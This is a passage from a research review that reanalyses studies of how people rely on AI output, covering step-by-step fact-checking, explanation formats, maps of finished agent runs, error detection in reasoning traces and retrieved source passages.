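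The third prediction was that people who judged the sub-facts more accurately would rely on the AI more appropriately. To test it, He and colleagues pooled the two step-by-step groups and split them in half by AR-Intermediate, the share of sub-facts a person judged correctly. The better half had higher final accuracy (0.70 against 0.58) and higher RAIR (0.59 against 0.41). They concluded that the results supported the prediction.

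They call the halves "high consideration" and "low consideration", but they measured how often people were right, not how hard people thought. A person might do well because of careful reading, good English, or prior knowledge of the subject, and any of these could also improve the final answer. The document-rating group was less accurate on the sub-facts, so the less accurate half probably contains more of its members, who may have been tired from rating documents.

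The workflow may well have held back good readers too. He and colleagues argue that it is effective for people who do well on the steps, because these people performed about as well as the other groups. But this compares the better half of one set of people with everyone in another, and the control group must have had good readers of its own. If reading skill predicted final accuracy as strongly there as it did in the step-by-step groups, the better half of the control group would have averaged about 0.75. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of the actual 0.70 and 0.58 for the step-by-step groups.

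RSR was nearly the same in both halves (0.56 and 0.55), so the experiment found no sign that people who check the steps well are better at recognising bad advice. However, RSR is so noisy here that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.15.

The correlations tell much the same story. Those for AR-Evidence, the score for document ratings, come from only 57 people.

| Correlation with | AR-Intermediate | AR-Evidence |
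|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.48* | 0.47* |
| Final accuracy where the first answer differed from the AI's | 0.31* | 0.30 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.30* | 0.23 |
| Switch fraction | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| RAIR | 0.27* | 0.13 |
| RSR | 0.09 | 0.12 |

*Significant at the study's threshold of 0.017.*

People who judged the documents well were more accurate in the end, but their ratings were not significantly related to any measure of reliance. He and colleagues still infer that transparency about the documents can help people rely on the AI appropriately. The correlation with accuracy can't support that, since good readers would probably do better with or without the ratings. The only group that had to rate documents was also the least accurate of the four.

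### What the experiment could not separate

All four groups saw the same documents, so the experiment can't show how having evidence compares with having none. Access to the documents also makes the control group a demanding comparison, and may partly explain why it did so well.

No group worked through the steps without also seeing the overview. The overview seems to have caused harm by itself, so a fifth group that saw the evidence for each step but not the AI's labels might have done better than the control group.

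The multi-step workflow also combined several changes. People saw the list of sub-facts before they answered, got the documents in groups, had to give a verdict on each sub-fact, and later saw their own answers beside the AI's. He and colleagues describe each group as differing from the one before by a single factor, but any of these changes could have produced the results. For instance, grouping the documents might have helped with the moth claim, and requiring verdicts might have made people lean towards "false".

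The quality checks may have favoured the control group. He and colleagues removed anyone from any group who finished in less than 15 minutes. Checking a claim in one go takes fewer actions than judging three sub-facts and perhaps rating nine documents, so a careless person could finish that quickly more easily in the control group than in the document-rating group. The control group might therefore have lost more of its careless members. The paper reports that 51 people were removed in total, but not how many came from each group.

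The sub-facts in these claims were also largely independent of one another, which He and colleagues recognise as a limitation. An overview might be more useful when the steps are linked, because it would show where a wrong name or date entered the process.

He and colleagues collected their data in January 2024, and current models are much more capable than GPT-3.5 and flan-t5-xl. When the AI is more accurate, a tendency to reject good advice lowers people's scores more. If people kept the same accuracy on right and wrong advice as in this experiment, but the AI was right 95% of the time instead of 70%, the control group would score about 84%, the overview group 83% and the multi-step group 77%. The multi-step group would outscore the overview group only if the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. People would probably learn to trust a more accurate system, which would narrow these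 gaps, but they might also become less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

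## Does an overall view of the system help people judge its output?

In the fact-checking experiment, an overview of the AI's steps made people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Researchers have tested other overall views, with mixed results. These views describe how a model behaves across many cases, show what information it uses, or map what an AI agent did during a finished task.

The map has the best results so far. In an experiment with 20 people, it raised the share of correct judgements from 30% to 65%. However, people could also open each step on the map, so they had more than an overview. Every task they reviewed contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%.

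### How a model behaves in general

In explainable AI, a general explanation covers a model's behaviour across all cases, and a local one covers a single prediction. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether general explanations are worth adding. In some studies, they improved people's understanding or kept people from trusting a model too much, while in others they only added work.

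The type of task may explain the disagreement. General explanations helped when people had to judge a prediction made from data, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, and couldn't easily see how the data led to that prediction. They had no effect when people could read a text and reach their own conclusion. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. It also suggests that a general explanation would add little when people check facts against documents.

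Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, set out to compare global and local explanations directly. They pooled data from two of their experiments, in which 242 people decided whether to accept loan applications or job candidates. Participants saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence score and one of two kinds of explanation. Local explanations showed how far each attribute, such as income or education, pushed the AI towards accepting or rejecting the applicant. Cau and Spano call the other kind "model-centric" and describe it as a summary of the model's overall logic.

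When the AI was right, people with local explanations made the right decision more often than people with model-centric explanations. The published coefficients imply rates of 59% and 49% when the AI's confidence was low, and 81% and 73% when it was high. The AI's confidence therefore made more than twice as much difference as the type of explanation. The right decision in all these cases was to agree with the AI, so local explanations may simply have made people more willing to follow it.

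Cau and Spano also examined cases in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In these cases, the effect of local explanations seemed to depend on "need for cognition", a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The explanations made people low in this trait less likely to copy the AI's mistake, but made people high in it more likely to do so. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group thought harder about the explanation and convinced themselves that the AI was right.

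That finding is fragile. It rests on 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.041). Neither the fall in the first group (p = 0.10) nor the rise in the second (about 1.3 standard errors, judging by the published figures) was significant by itself.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people copied these mistakes. According to the text, local explanations lowered the rate from 28% to 11% in the first group and raised it from 17% to 24% in the second. For job candidates, the coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second. The lower figures may describe the loan applications, but the paper doesn't say so.

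Neither experiment seems to have tested a summary of the whole model by itself, which is a more basic problem. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes the loan experiment in full. In that experiment, the "model-centric" group saw an if-then rule that mainly explained the AI's decision on the application in front of them. The rule listed conditions that were enough to produce the AI's recommendation, and participants also saw how reliable the rule was and how many other applications it covered.

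For the job candidates, *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) lists four types of explanation: one about the single prediction, one giving statistics about all the training data, one mixing local and general information about the model, and a hybrid. The pooled analysis apparently used the third type as its general explanation.

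The training-data statistics come closest to a purely general view in either experiment. Cau and Spano found no significant differences in accuracy or over-reliance between the four explanation types. Participants had to request the explanations, so some may have seen little of them.

The original results also give less support to local explanations than the pooled analysis does. In the loan experiment, explanations based on each attribute's contribution did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.035, against a threshold of 0.01), and need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy. People were clearly more likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was high, with odds of agreement 3.4 times as high. Two of the AI's three wrong recommendations came with high confidence, and the pooled analysis of over-reliance leaves out those two.

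Explaining a single prediction can also make it harder for people to judge. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on an AI, but much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. People distinguished right from wrong predictions most clearly when they saw the prediction alone.

### What the AI takes into account

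Restaurant managers need hourly revenue forecasts for the coming week to schedule staff. In a field study by Vössing and colleagues (2022), two managers used an AI that made these forecasts and let them change them. Their restaurants belonged to the same chain and were less than a kilometre apart. After three weeks of normal use, each manager got one new feature for another three weeks.

The first manager could see the weather forecasts, past revenue and holidays that the AI used. Vössing and colleagues describe this as explaining the AI's reasoning, though it showed only the inputs, not how the AI combined them. The second manager could see nearby events, which the AI did not take into account. These events were meant to convey the uncertainty of the AI's forecast.

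| Before → after the new feature | Manager who saw the AI's inputs | Manager who saw events the AI ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's technical competence | 3.8 → 5.6 | Little change |
| Trust in the AI's reliability | Not reported separately | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| Forecasts the manager changed | 35% → 63% | 53% → 51% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 50% → 44% | 46% → 41% |
| Effect of the changes on forecast error | +4.2% → −4.4% | +0.7% → −1.7% |

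The first manager trusted the AI more but overrode it almost twice as often, while the second trusted it less and overrode it about as often as before. Both managers had been making the forecasts worse and now made them better, so a trust questionnaire alone would have been misleading about the second feature. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Peters, 2026) finds that the wider literature still lacks a clear account of how explanations affect people's perceptions and how those perceptions affect outcomes.

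Vössing and colleagues say that both features reduced the number of changes in the wrong direction. For the first manager, these fell only as a share of all changes. They rose from about 17% of all forecasts to 28%, because this manager changed many more forecasts. Accuracy still improved, perhaps partly because far fewer of the changes went too far.

With one manager per feature, the study can't separate the effect of a feature from the habits of the person using it. The weeks before may also have been easier or harder to forecast than the weeks after. The second manager may have improved just by learning about a concert or a football match, without understanding the AI any better. The result is still useful to designers, because telling people what a system leaves out shows them where their own knowledge could help.

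### A map of a finished agent run

An AI agent may search files, call other programs and write to several places before it reports that a task is done. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the log of these actions into a map. Boxes represent the operations, and lines show how data passed between them. Users can click on a box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, or run that step again.

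The tool first matches the actions in the log to a catalogue of known operations. A language model then reconstructs how the operations fit together, and a program checks the connections and draws the map. The map could therefore contain mistakes about what the agent did. Wu and colleagues checked the tool only on the tasks in their experiment.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week completed the experiment. They read a workplace scenario and the prompt, watched a replay of the agent's run, and judged whether it had completed the task correctly. They always had the prompt, a checklist of the agent's steps and its final output, and in some sessions they also had the map. Each person did two or three sessions, 46 in total, and worked both with and without the map.

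| Task | What went wrong | Correct without map | Correct with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send relevant news articles to the chat app Slack and the rest to a spreadsheet | The prompt swapped the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Save books to a full list and to separate fiction and non-fiction lists | The prompt left out the non-fiction list | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent added all the reviews, including ones already there | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
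| Screen CVs for a job that required a European location | The agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The difference was statistically significant after Wu and colleagues adjusted for the task and the order of sessions, but its size is very uncertain. In their model, the odds of a correct judgement were about 14 times as high with the map as without it (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 100).

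People with the map also understood the run better. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%.

Wu and colleagues used screen recordings to see how people reached their judgements. In the next table, "comparing sources" includes checking the prompt against the output or rerunning a step to see whether the result matched.

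| How people reviewed the run | Correct without map | Correct with map |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 | No sessions |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 | No sessions |
| Looked only at the map | Not possible | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at the output and the map, without comparing them | Not possible | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Across both versions, people who compared sources were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output often checked that something was there but not whether it was right. One participant accepted the CV screening because the spreadsheet had three rows and there were three CVs, and likened this to trusting the summary on a bank statement.

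People compared sources only a little more often with the map (13 sessions) than without it (10 sessions). If people with the map had succeeded at the same rates as people without it, the three extra sessions would have added fewer than two correct judgements, but the actual increase was eight. Most of the gain came from people doing better with the map whether or not they compared sources. Comparing sources may not have caused success either, because someone who has already noticed a problem has more reason to keep looking.

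### Did people get better at spotting errors, or just more suspicious?

Wu and colleagues chose only runs that contained an error, so the experiment measures how often people caught bad work but not how often they rejected good work. A map that made everyone more suspicious would have raised the score even if it didn't help them understand the run.

There are signs that the map did more than make participants generally suspicious. Of those who found the errors in the news and book tasks, 70% said the map had helped them notice. One said of the book task, "There should be a third branch." General suspicion should also have raised scores on every task, but the map made a difference of only one person on the CV task. With five or six people in each cell, though, this difference between tasks could be due to chance.

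The distinction would matter a lot in ordinary use, where most runs may be fine. Suppose 10 of every 100 runs contain an error and a map raises the share of errors people catch from 30% to 65%, as it did here. Suppose it also raises the share of good runs they wrongly reject from 5% to 15%. People would then catch three or four more errors but reject nine more good runs. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long it takes to recheck a good run. Wu and colleagues don't report false alarms or how long people spent reviewing.

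### Errors of structure and errors of content

An agent makes a structural error when it runs the wrong steps, leaves one out or sends a result to the wrong place. It makes a content error when it runs the right steps in the right order but gets a fact wrong in one of them. In the fact-checking system, splitting a claim badly is a structural error, and labelling a false sub-fact "true" is a content error.

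A map shows structure directly. In the news task, the lines led to the wrong destinations, and in the book task a branch was missing. People with the map got 10 of 11 judgements right on these two tasks, compared with 5 of 12 without it. In the CV task, the map would have looked much the same whether the location was real or fictional, so a person had to look at the CV and question the place name to find the error.

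The customer review case shows that structural errors can be hard to see even on a map. The agent read the reviews already in the spreadsheet but never used them to filter out duplicates. The map showed the two steps without a connection between them, and four of the six people with the map overlooked this. A missing connection is probably harder to notice than a missing branch because the reader has to know that one step should have depended on the other.

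Wu and colleagues conclude that the map helps most when the structure reveals the error. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin because only one of the four tasks had an error of content. Another possible explanation is that the map was especially good at showing people that the instructions did not match the scenario. The fault lay in the prompt in both tasks that almost everyone got right with the map, while the agent had made the mistake in the other two.

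To find content errors, people usually have to open a step and know enough to question what is in it. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that helped clinicians build a model for deciding which patients to test for traumatic brain injury. A language model picked out useful concepts from medical notes, and the clinicians could read each concept and see its weight.

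The team noticed that the model gave a lot of weight to "brain bleed". The term reflected information that doctors would have only after the test, so the model was partly relying on the answer it was supposed to predict. The team removed the affected cases and started again. A diagram showing that the system had extracted concepts, labelled the notes and trained a model would probably not have revealed the problem.

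Sivaraman and colleagues argue that designers should build such systems around intermediate results that experts can read and correct. They report that each round of review took the team only one or two hours. However, they helped build the system and did not compare it with one that hid the intermediate results. The case therefore shows that experts can find an error this way, but not how often they would.

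### Why a map could help when the fact-checking overview did harm

The two experiments tested different kinds of errors. He and colleagues used only claims that the AI had split correctly, so the overview had no structural errors to reveal and could only repeat the AI's wrong labels. Three of the four tasks in the Trace2Flow experiment had structural errors, which a map is well suited to show.

People reviewing the agent could also compare the map with the scenario, which told them what the agent should have done. They could therefore notice a missing list of non-fiction books without knowing anything about books. People with the fact-checking overview had no such standard for the labels, and the overview did not show them which documents belonged to which sub-fact.

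The comparison groups also differed. In the fact-checking experiment, the control group saw no steps. In the Trace2Flow experiment, people without the map had a checklist of completed steps, the closest equivalent to the fact-checking overview, and still missed the error 70% of the time. The Trace2Flow experiment therefore shows that a detailed map can improve on a simple list of steps, but it provides no evidence that the list itself helps.

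That map combined global and local transparency. Seven participants said they valued being able to open individual steps, and both people who looked only at the map got the answer wrong. To find out how much the overall view contributed, researchers would need to give one group a map with steps that don't open. They would also need to include runs without errors and more errors of content.

The maps were a realistic size. Wu and colleagues examined 10,803 automated workflows shared online and found that the longest path through a typical one had eight steps, compared with five to ten in the workflows behind their tasks. The participants were less typical, since all used AI agents every week and none was older than 32, whereas most people in the fact-checking experiment knew little about language models. Even in this experienced group, one participant found the map more confusing than helpful.

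## Can people find mistakes by reading the individual steps?

People can find most mistakes in an AI's steps if the mistakes are visible in the text and the reader knows enough to recognise them. In short worked solutions, readers noticed more than nine in ten planted errors, although the experiment made this easier than it would normally be. When the error was a missing step, only about four in ten people noticed. On exam problems chosen to be too hard for them, people accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers whether or not they could read its reasoning, but reading it made them more likely to accept right answers.

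### Errors planted in short solutions

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people find errors when an AI sets out its reasoning in different ways. They recruited 50 people from university classes and had GPT-5 answer arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. One of their six formats was a direct answer, and the other five showed some reasoning:

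- Step by step: the model reasons from start to finish with no set structure.
- Self-consistency: the model writes several step-by-step solutions and takes the most common answer.
- Plan-and-Solve: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Least-to-Most: the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order, much as the fact-checking system splits a claim into sub-facts.
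- Buffer of Thoughts: the model applies a general template for that type of problem.

The solutions averaged about four steps. Lim and colleagues changed one step in some of them to include a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants picked the step they thought was faulty, or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Noticed an error in a flawed solution | Picked the right step, among people who picked one | Picked the right step, among all flawed solutions | Reported an error in a correct solution |
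|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

People noticed errors about equally often in every format, but they were much better at locating them in some formats than in others. Lim and colleagues conclude that plain step-by-step text is the best format for checking. They report no significance tests, and their counts support only part of this conclusion.

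The difference in false alarms between step-by-step text and Least-to-Most is only three people (Fisher exact test, p = 0.24). The difference from Plan-and-Solve is no more convincing (p = 0.42). Some of these false alarms may not be reports of an error, because "I cannot determine" also counts as a false alarm.

The comparison with Least-to-Most also involves different mixes of problems. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts versions. If equal numbers of people got each kind of problem, factual questions made up about two thirds of the correct step-by-step solutions but only about a third of the correct Least-to-Most solutions. People may simply raise fewer false alarms on factual questions.

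The difference in locating errors between step-by-step text and Plan-and-Solve is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004). However, the Plan-and-Solve figure comes from only six flawed solutions, and some of the planted errors may have been ambiguous. None of the 12 people who found the right step in Plan-and-Solve solutions chose the intended type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for step-by-step text. A mistake in a plan can also reappear when the model carries out the plan, so a reader might reasonably point to a later step.

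The high rate of noticing errors probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Someone who had already read a correct version could notice that the next one disagreed with it, without checking any of the steps. A person who asks an AI a question usually gets one solution and has nothing to compare it with.

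### Do people know which steps matter?

On a separate problem, Lim and colleagues asked participants where the reasoning changed direction, which step led most directly to the answer, and which step added an important supporting fact. They conclude that structure helps people see where the reasoning changes direction but not which steps matter.

The first half of that conclusion is weak. With Buffer of Thoughts, 64% of people identified a shift, compared with 60% for Plan-and-Solve, 58% for step-by-step text and 56% for Least-to-Most. The gap between Plan-and-Solve and step-by-step text is one person in 50. Choosing any step counted as identifying a shift, so these figures don't show whether people chose sensibly.

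There is better evidence that people disagree about which steps matter. Lim and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on which step led most directly to the answer was 0.30 with step-by-step text, 0.26 with Plan-and-Solve, 0.19 with Least-to-Most and 0.11 with Buffer of Thoughts. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since two steps can be equally important. But if readers choose so differently, many would probably start checking in the wrong place.

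People's preferences did not indicate which format worked best. Plan-and-Solve got the most votes for overall usefulness, 13 of 50, although people who used it often picked the wrong step. Step-by-step text and Least-to-Most got 11 votes each, so the votes do not show a strong preference for structure.

### When the mistake is a missing step

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in an AI's reasoning about moral questions. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by the AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The flawed versions contained one of three errors:

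- An omission left out a step that the verdict depended on.
- A contradiction made one step conflict with another.
- A hallucination added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
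|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to notice an omission they have to work out what should have been there, as with the missing connection on the map of an agent's run. Even the 39% overstates how often people spotted the omission, because 15.5% reported an error when none was planted.

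Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have filled in the missing step themselves because it seemed too obvious to mention. Leaving out an obvious step isn't a mistake in ordinary writing, so some of the people who "missed" an omission may have judged the reasoning sensibly.

When Park and colleagues gave six AI models the same task, the models also caught fewer omissions (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%). When the request described the types of error to look for, detection of omissions rose from 31% to 79% with no increase in false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations. Nobody has tested whether similar instructions would help the human readers.

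Omissions also seem to be common in reasoning that nobody has tampered with. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most frequent error in all six models' explanations, at roughly 56% to 68%. They describe these figures as shares of all the explanations they examined, but a related check gives an overall error rate of only 23%, so the figures may instead be shares of the errors.

### Judging the steps by the conclusion

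Flaws in the reasoning lowered people's trust, although Park and colleagues say that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". Agreement and trust were closely linked (a correlation of 0.82), but even when the verdict matched the label in the dataset, trust was lower for reasoning with a contradiction (3.10) than for sound reasoning (4.45). Trust in sound reasoning fell further, to 1.97, when the verdict didn't match the label.

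The verdict also affected how often people reported errors:

| Reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict matched the label | Reported an error when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict didn't match, people caught more of the planted errors but also reported many more errors in sound reasoning. For contradictions, the gap between how often they reported errors in flawed reasoning and in sound reasoning was 51 percentage points with a matching verdict and 55 without one. For omissions, the gap was 27 points with a matching verdict and 21 without one. A verdict they disagreed with seems to have made people more suspicious, but not much better at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

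People who noticed a flaw had less trust, averaging 1.99, compared with 3.12 for people who missed it and 3.23 for people who read sound reasoning. This suggests that the main difficulty was noticing the flaw rather than responding to it, though people who reported errors may have been more sceptical of the AI to begin with.

Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", seemed to make people less critical. They reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations, compared with 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of cautious ones. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that confident wording makes people detect fewer errors. But the three rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for flawed reasoning, so they must include explanations without errors. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

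### Problems that readers can't solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied readers who had some relevant knowledge but not enough to work out the answer. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers.

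Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, arguments that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. Everyone earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
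| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it depends on how people treat right answers as well as wrong ones. People with no explanation accepted 54.2% of wrong answers and 60.4% of right ones. Since half of the answers were wrong, their false trust rate was 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. People with the full trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers and 75.0% of right ones, which gives a rate of 54.0 ÷ (54.0 + 75.0), or 41.9%. The rate was lower with the trace almost entirely because people accepted more right answers.

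Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their results, however, false trust was highest with no explanation. They attribute that high rate to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but the results still contradict the claimed increase.

They also conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", but the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The claim fits one-sided arguments a little better, since they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4.

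The results section contains no significance tests. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so the 15-point rise is a little over two standard errors if every judgement was independent. The rise may be less certain than that, because each person made several judgements.

The difficulty of finding a wrong step could explain why a trace helps people recognise right answers but not wrong ones. A high-school graduate may be able to follow a derivation they could never have produced, and if the steps are sound, following them gives a reason to accept the answer. But if one is wrong, the reader has to find it among many steps that look equally technical.

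Readers may also have been influenced by how muddled a trace looked. People said that 43.5% of the full traces did not help them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted only 36% of the answers that came with these traces, compared with 87% of the others. Based on the published figures, about 56% of the traces rated unhelpful led to a wrong answer, compared with 45% of those rated helpful, so a trace's appearance was at best a weak clue to whether the answer was correct. People rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

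Traces did not help everyone. Among people who said they knew the solution immediately, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those who also saw the trace. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, those who saw the trace did better, at 59% compared with 47%. The first comparison seems to rest on few judgements, so it is only weak evidence that a plausible trace can lead people to abandon what they know.

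### Arguments on both sides

For the two-sided explanations, a second model wrote up to 250 words on why each answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong, without being told which answers were correct. In one example from the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but the AI had made none of them. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether such a warning describes a real mistake.

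Palod and colleagues describe two-sided arguments as the only format in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with no explanation. But their figures show the same pattern, with smaller changes, for summaries of the trace. With two-sided arguments, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54% to 47%, a drop of only about one standard error.

People accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, whether they saw two-sided arguments or full traces. Those who saw two-sided arguments were more cautious about all the answers, which would lead them to reject more right answers if the AI were more accurate. If people kept the same habits with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with two-sided arguments. Out of 100 answers, they would reject about one more wrong answer and about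 seven more right ones with the arguments than with the trace. That could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does serious harm.

### Making the steps easier to read

A full trace can be far longer than the four-step solutions that Lim and colleagues used. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, for one small model's traces on mathematical questions. Mainstream products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), and Palod and colleagues report that leading companies show what appears to be a summary.

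Summaries of a model's reasoning are easier to follow than the full traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), groups of 25 people rated different versions of a model's reasoning from 1 to 5. Full DeepSeek R1 traces scored 3.46 for being able to follow each step without confusion, and summaries scored 4.54. Participants also found full traces more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.87). These ratings measure how people experienced the text, but participants did not have to find mistakes in it.

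People can find an explanation helpful even when it does little to help them judge the answer. In the exam experiment, people called 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full traces. But the group with one-sided arguments accepted the most wrong answers. A second model had written those arguments after seeing the first model's answer, so they couldn't show how the first model had reached it.

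Felder and colleagues kept the full text but arranged it visually. Their tool uses a language model to group the steps into phases, such as a first attempt and later checks, and gives each phase a summary that opens to show the original wording. Eighteen people each used two visual layouts and the plain text. They described the model's strategy better with the layouts, and found one of the layouts significantly less work than the plain text. One measure of understanding slightly favored the layouts, because it asked people to estimate how much of the trace was checking, and the layouts displayed that share.

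The layouts did not improve people's judgement of whether the final answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the plain text, compared with 17 and 16 with the two layouts. The questions were easy enough for people to check for themselves, and Felder and colleagues planted no errors in the traces, so the experiment couldn't show whether a clearer layout helps people find a faulty step.

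## How do retrieved documents change reliance on an AI's answer?

Short passages from a source help people catch an AI's wrong answers, but people who see only passages also reject more right answers than people who have the whole document. People who see an explanation written by an AI accept nearly all the right answers, but also most of the wrong ones. The experiment behind these findings excluded participants who ignored the evidence. In ordinary use, people seldom open the sources. In March 2025, Google users clicked a source cited in an AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

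### The full article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants checked five answers: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The AI, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong answers. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

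One group of participants could open the full article, and another could open only the three paragraphs that the BM25 formula ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third group could open an explanation from an AI but could not see the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
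| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught* | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected* | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

*Calculated from accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.*

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08). People with the explanation missed most of the wrong answers, but they offset this by accepting almost every right one. Irons and colleagues found that this group was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than each of the other groups.

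Whether people saw passages or the full article, they accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so passages did not make them better at telling the two apart. People with passages accepted both right and wrong answers less often, and they decided faster.

For the explanation group, the gap was only 39 points. But a measure from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes, makes the three groups look much more alike:

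d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. d′ is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for the explanation. By this measure, the explanation mainly made people more inclined to say yes. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages and because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in a rate as high as 98%.

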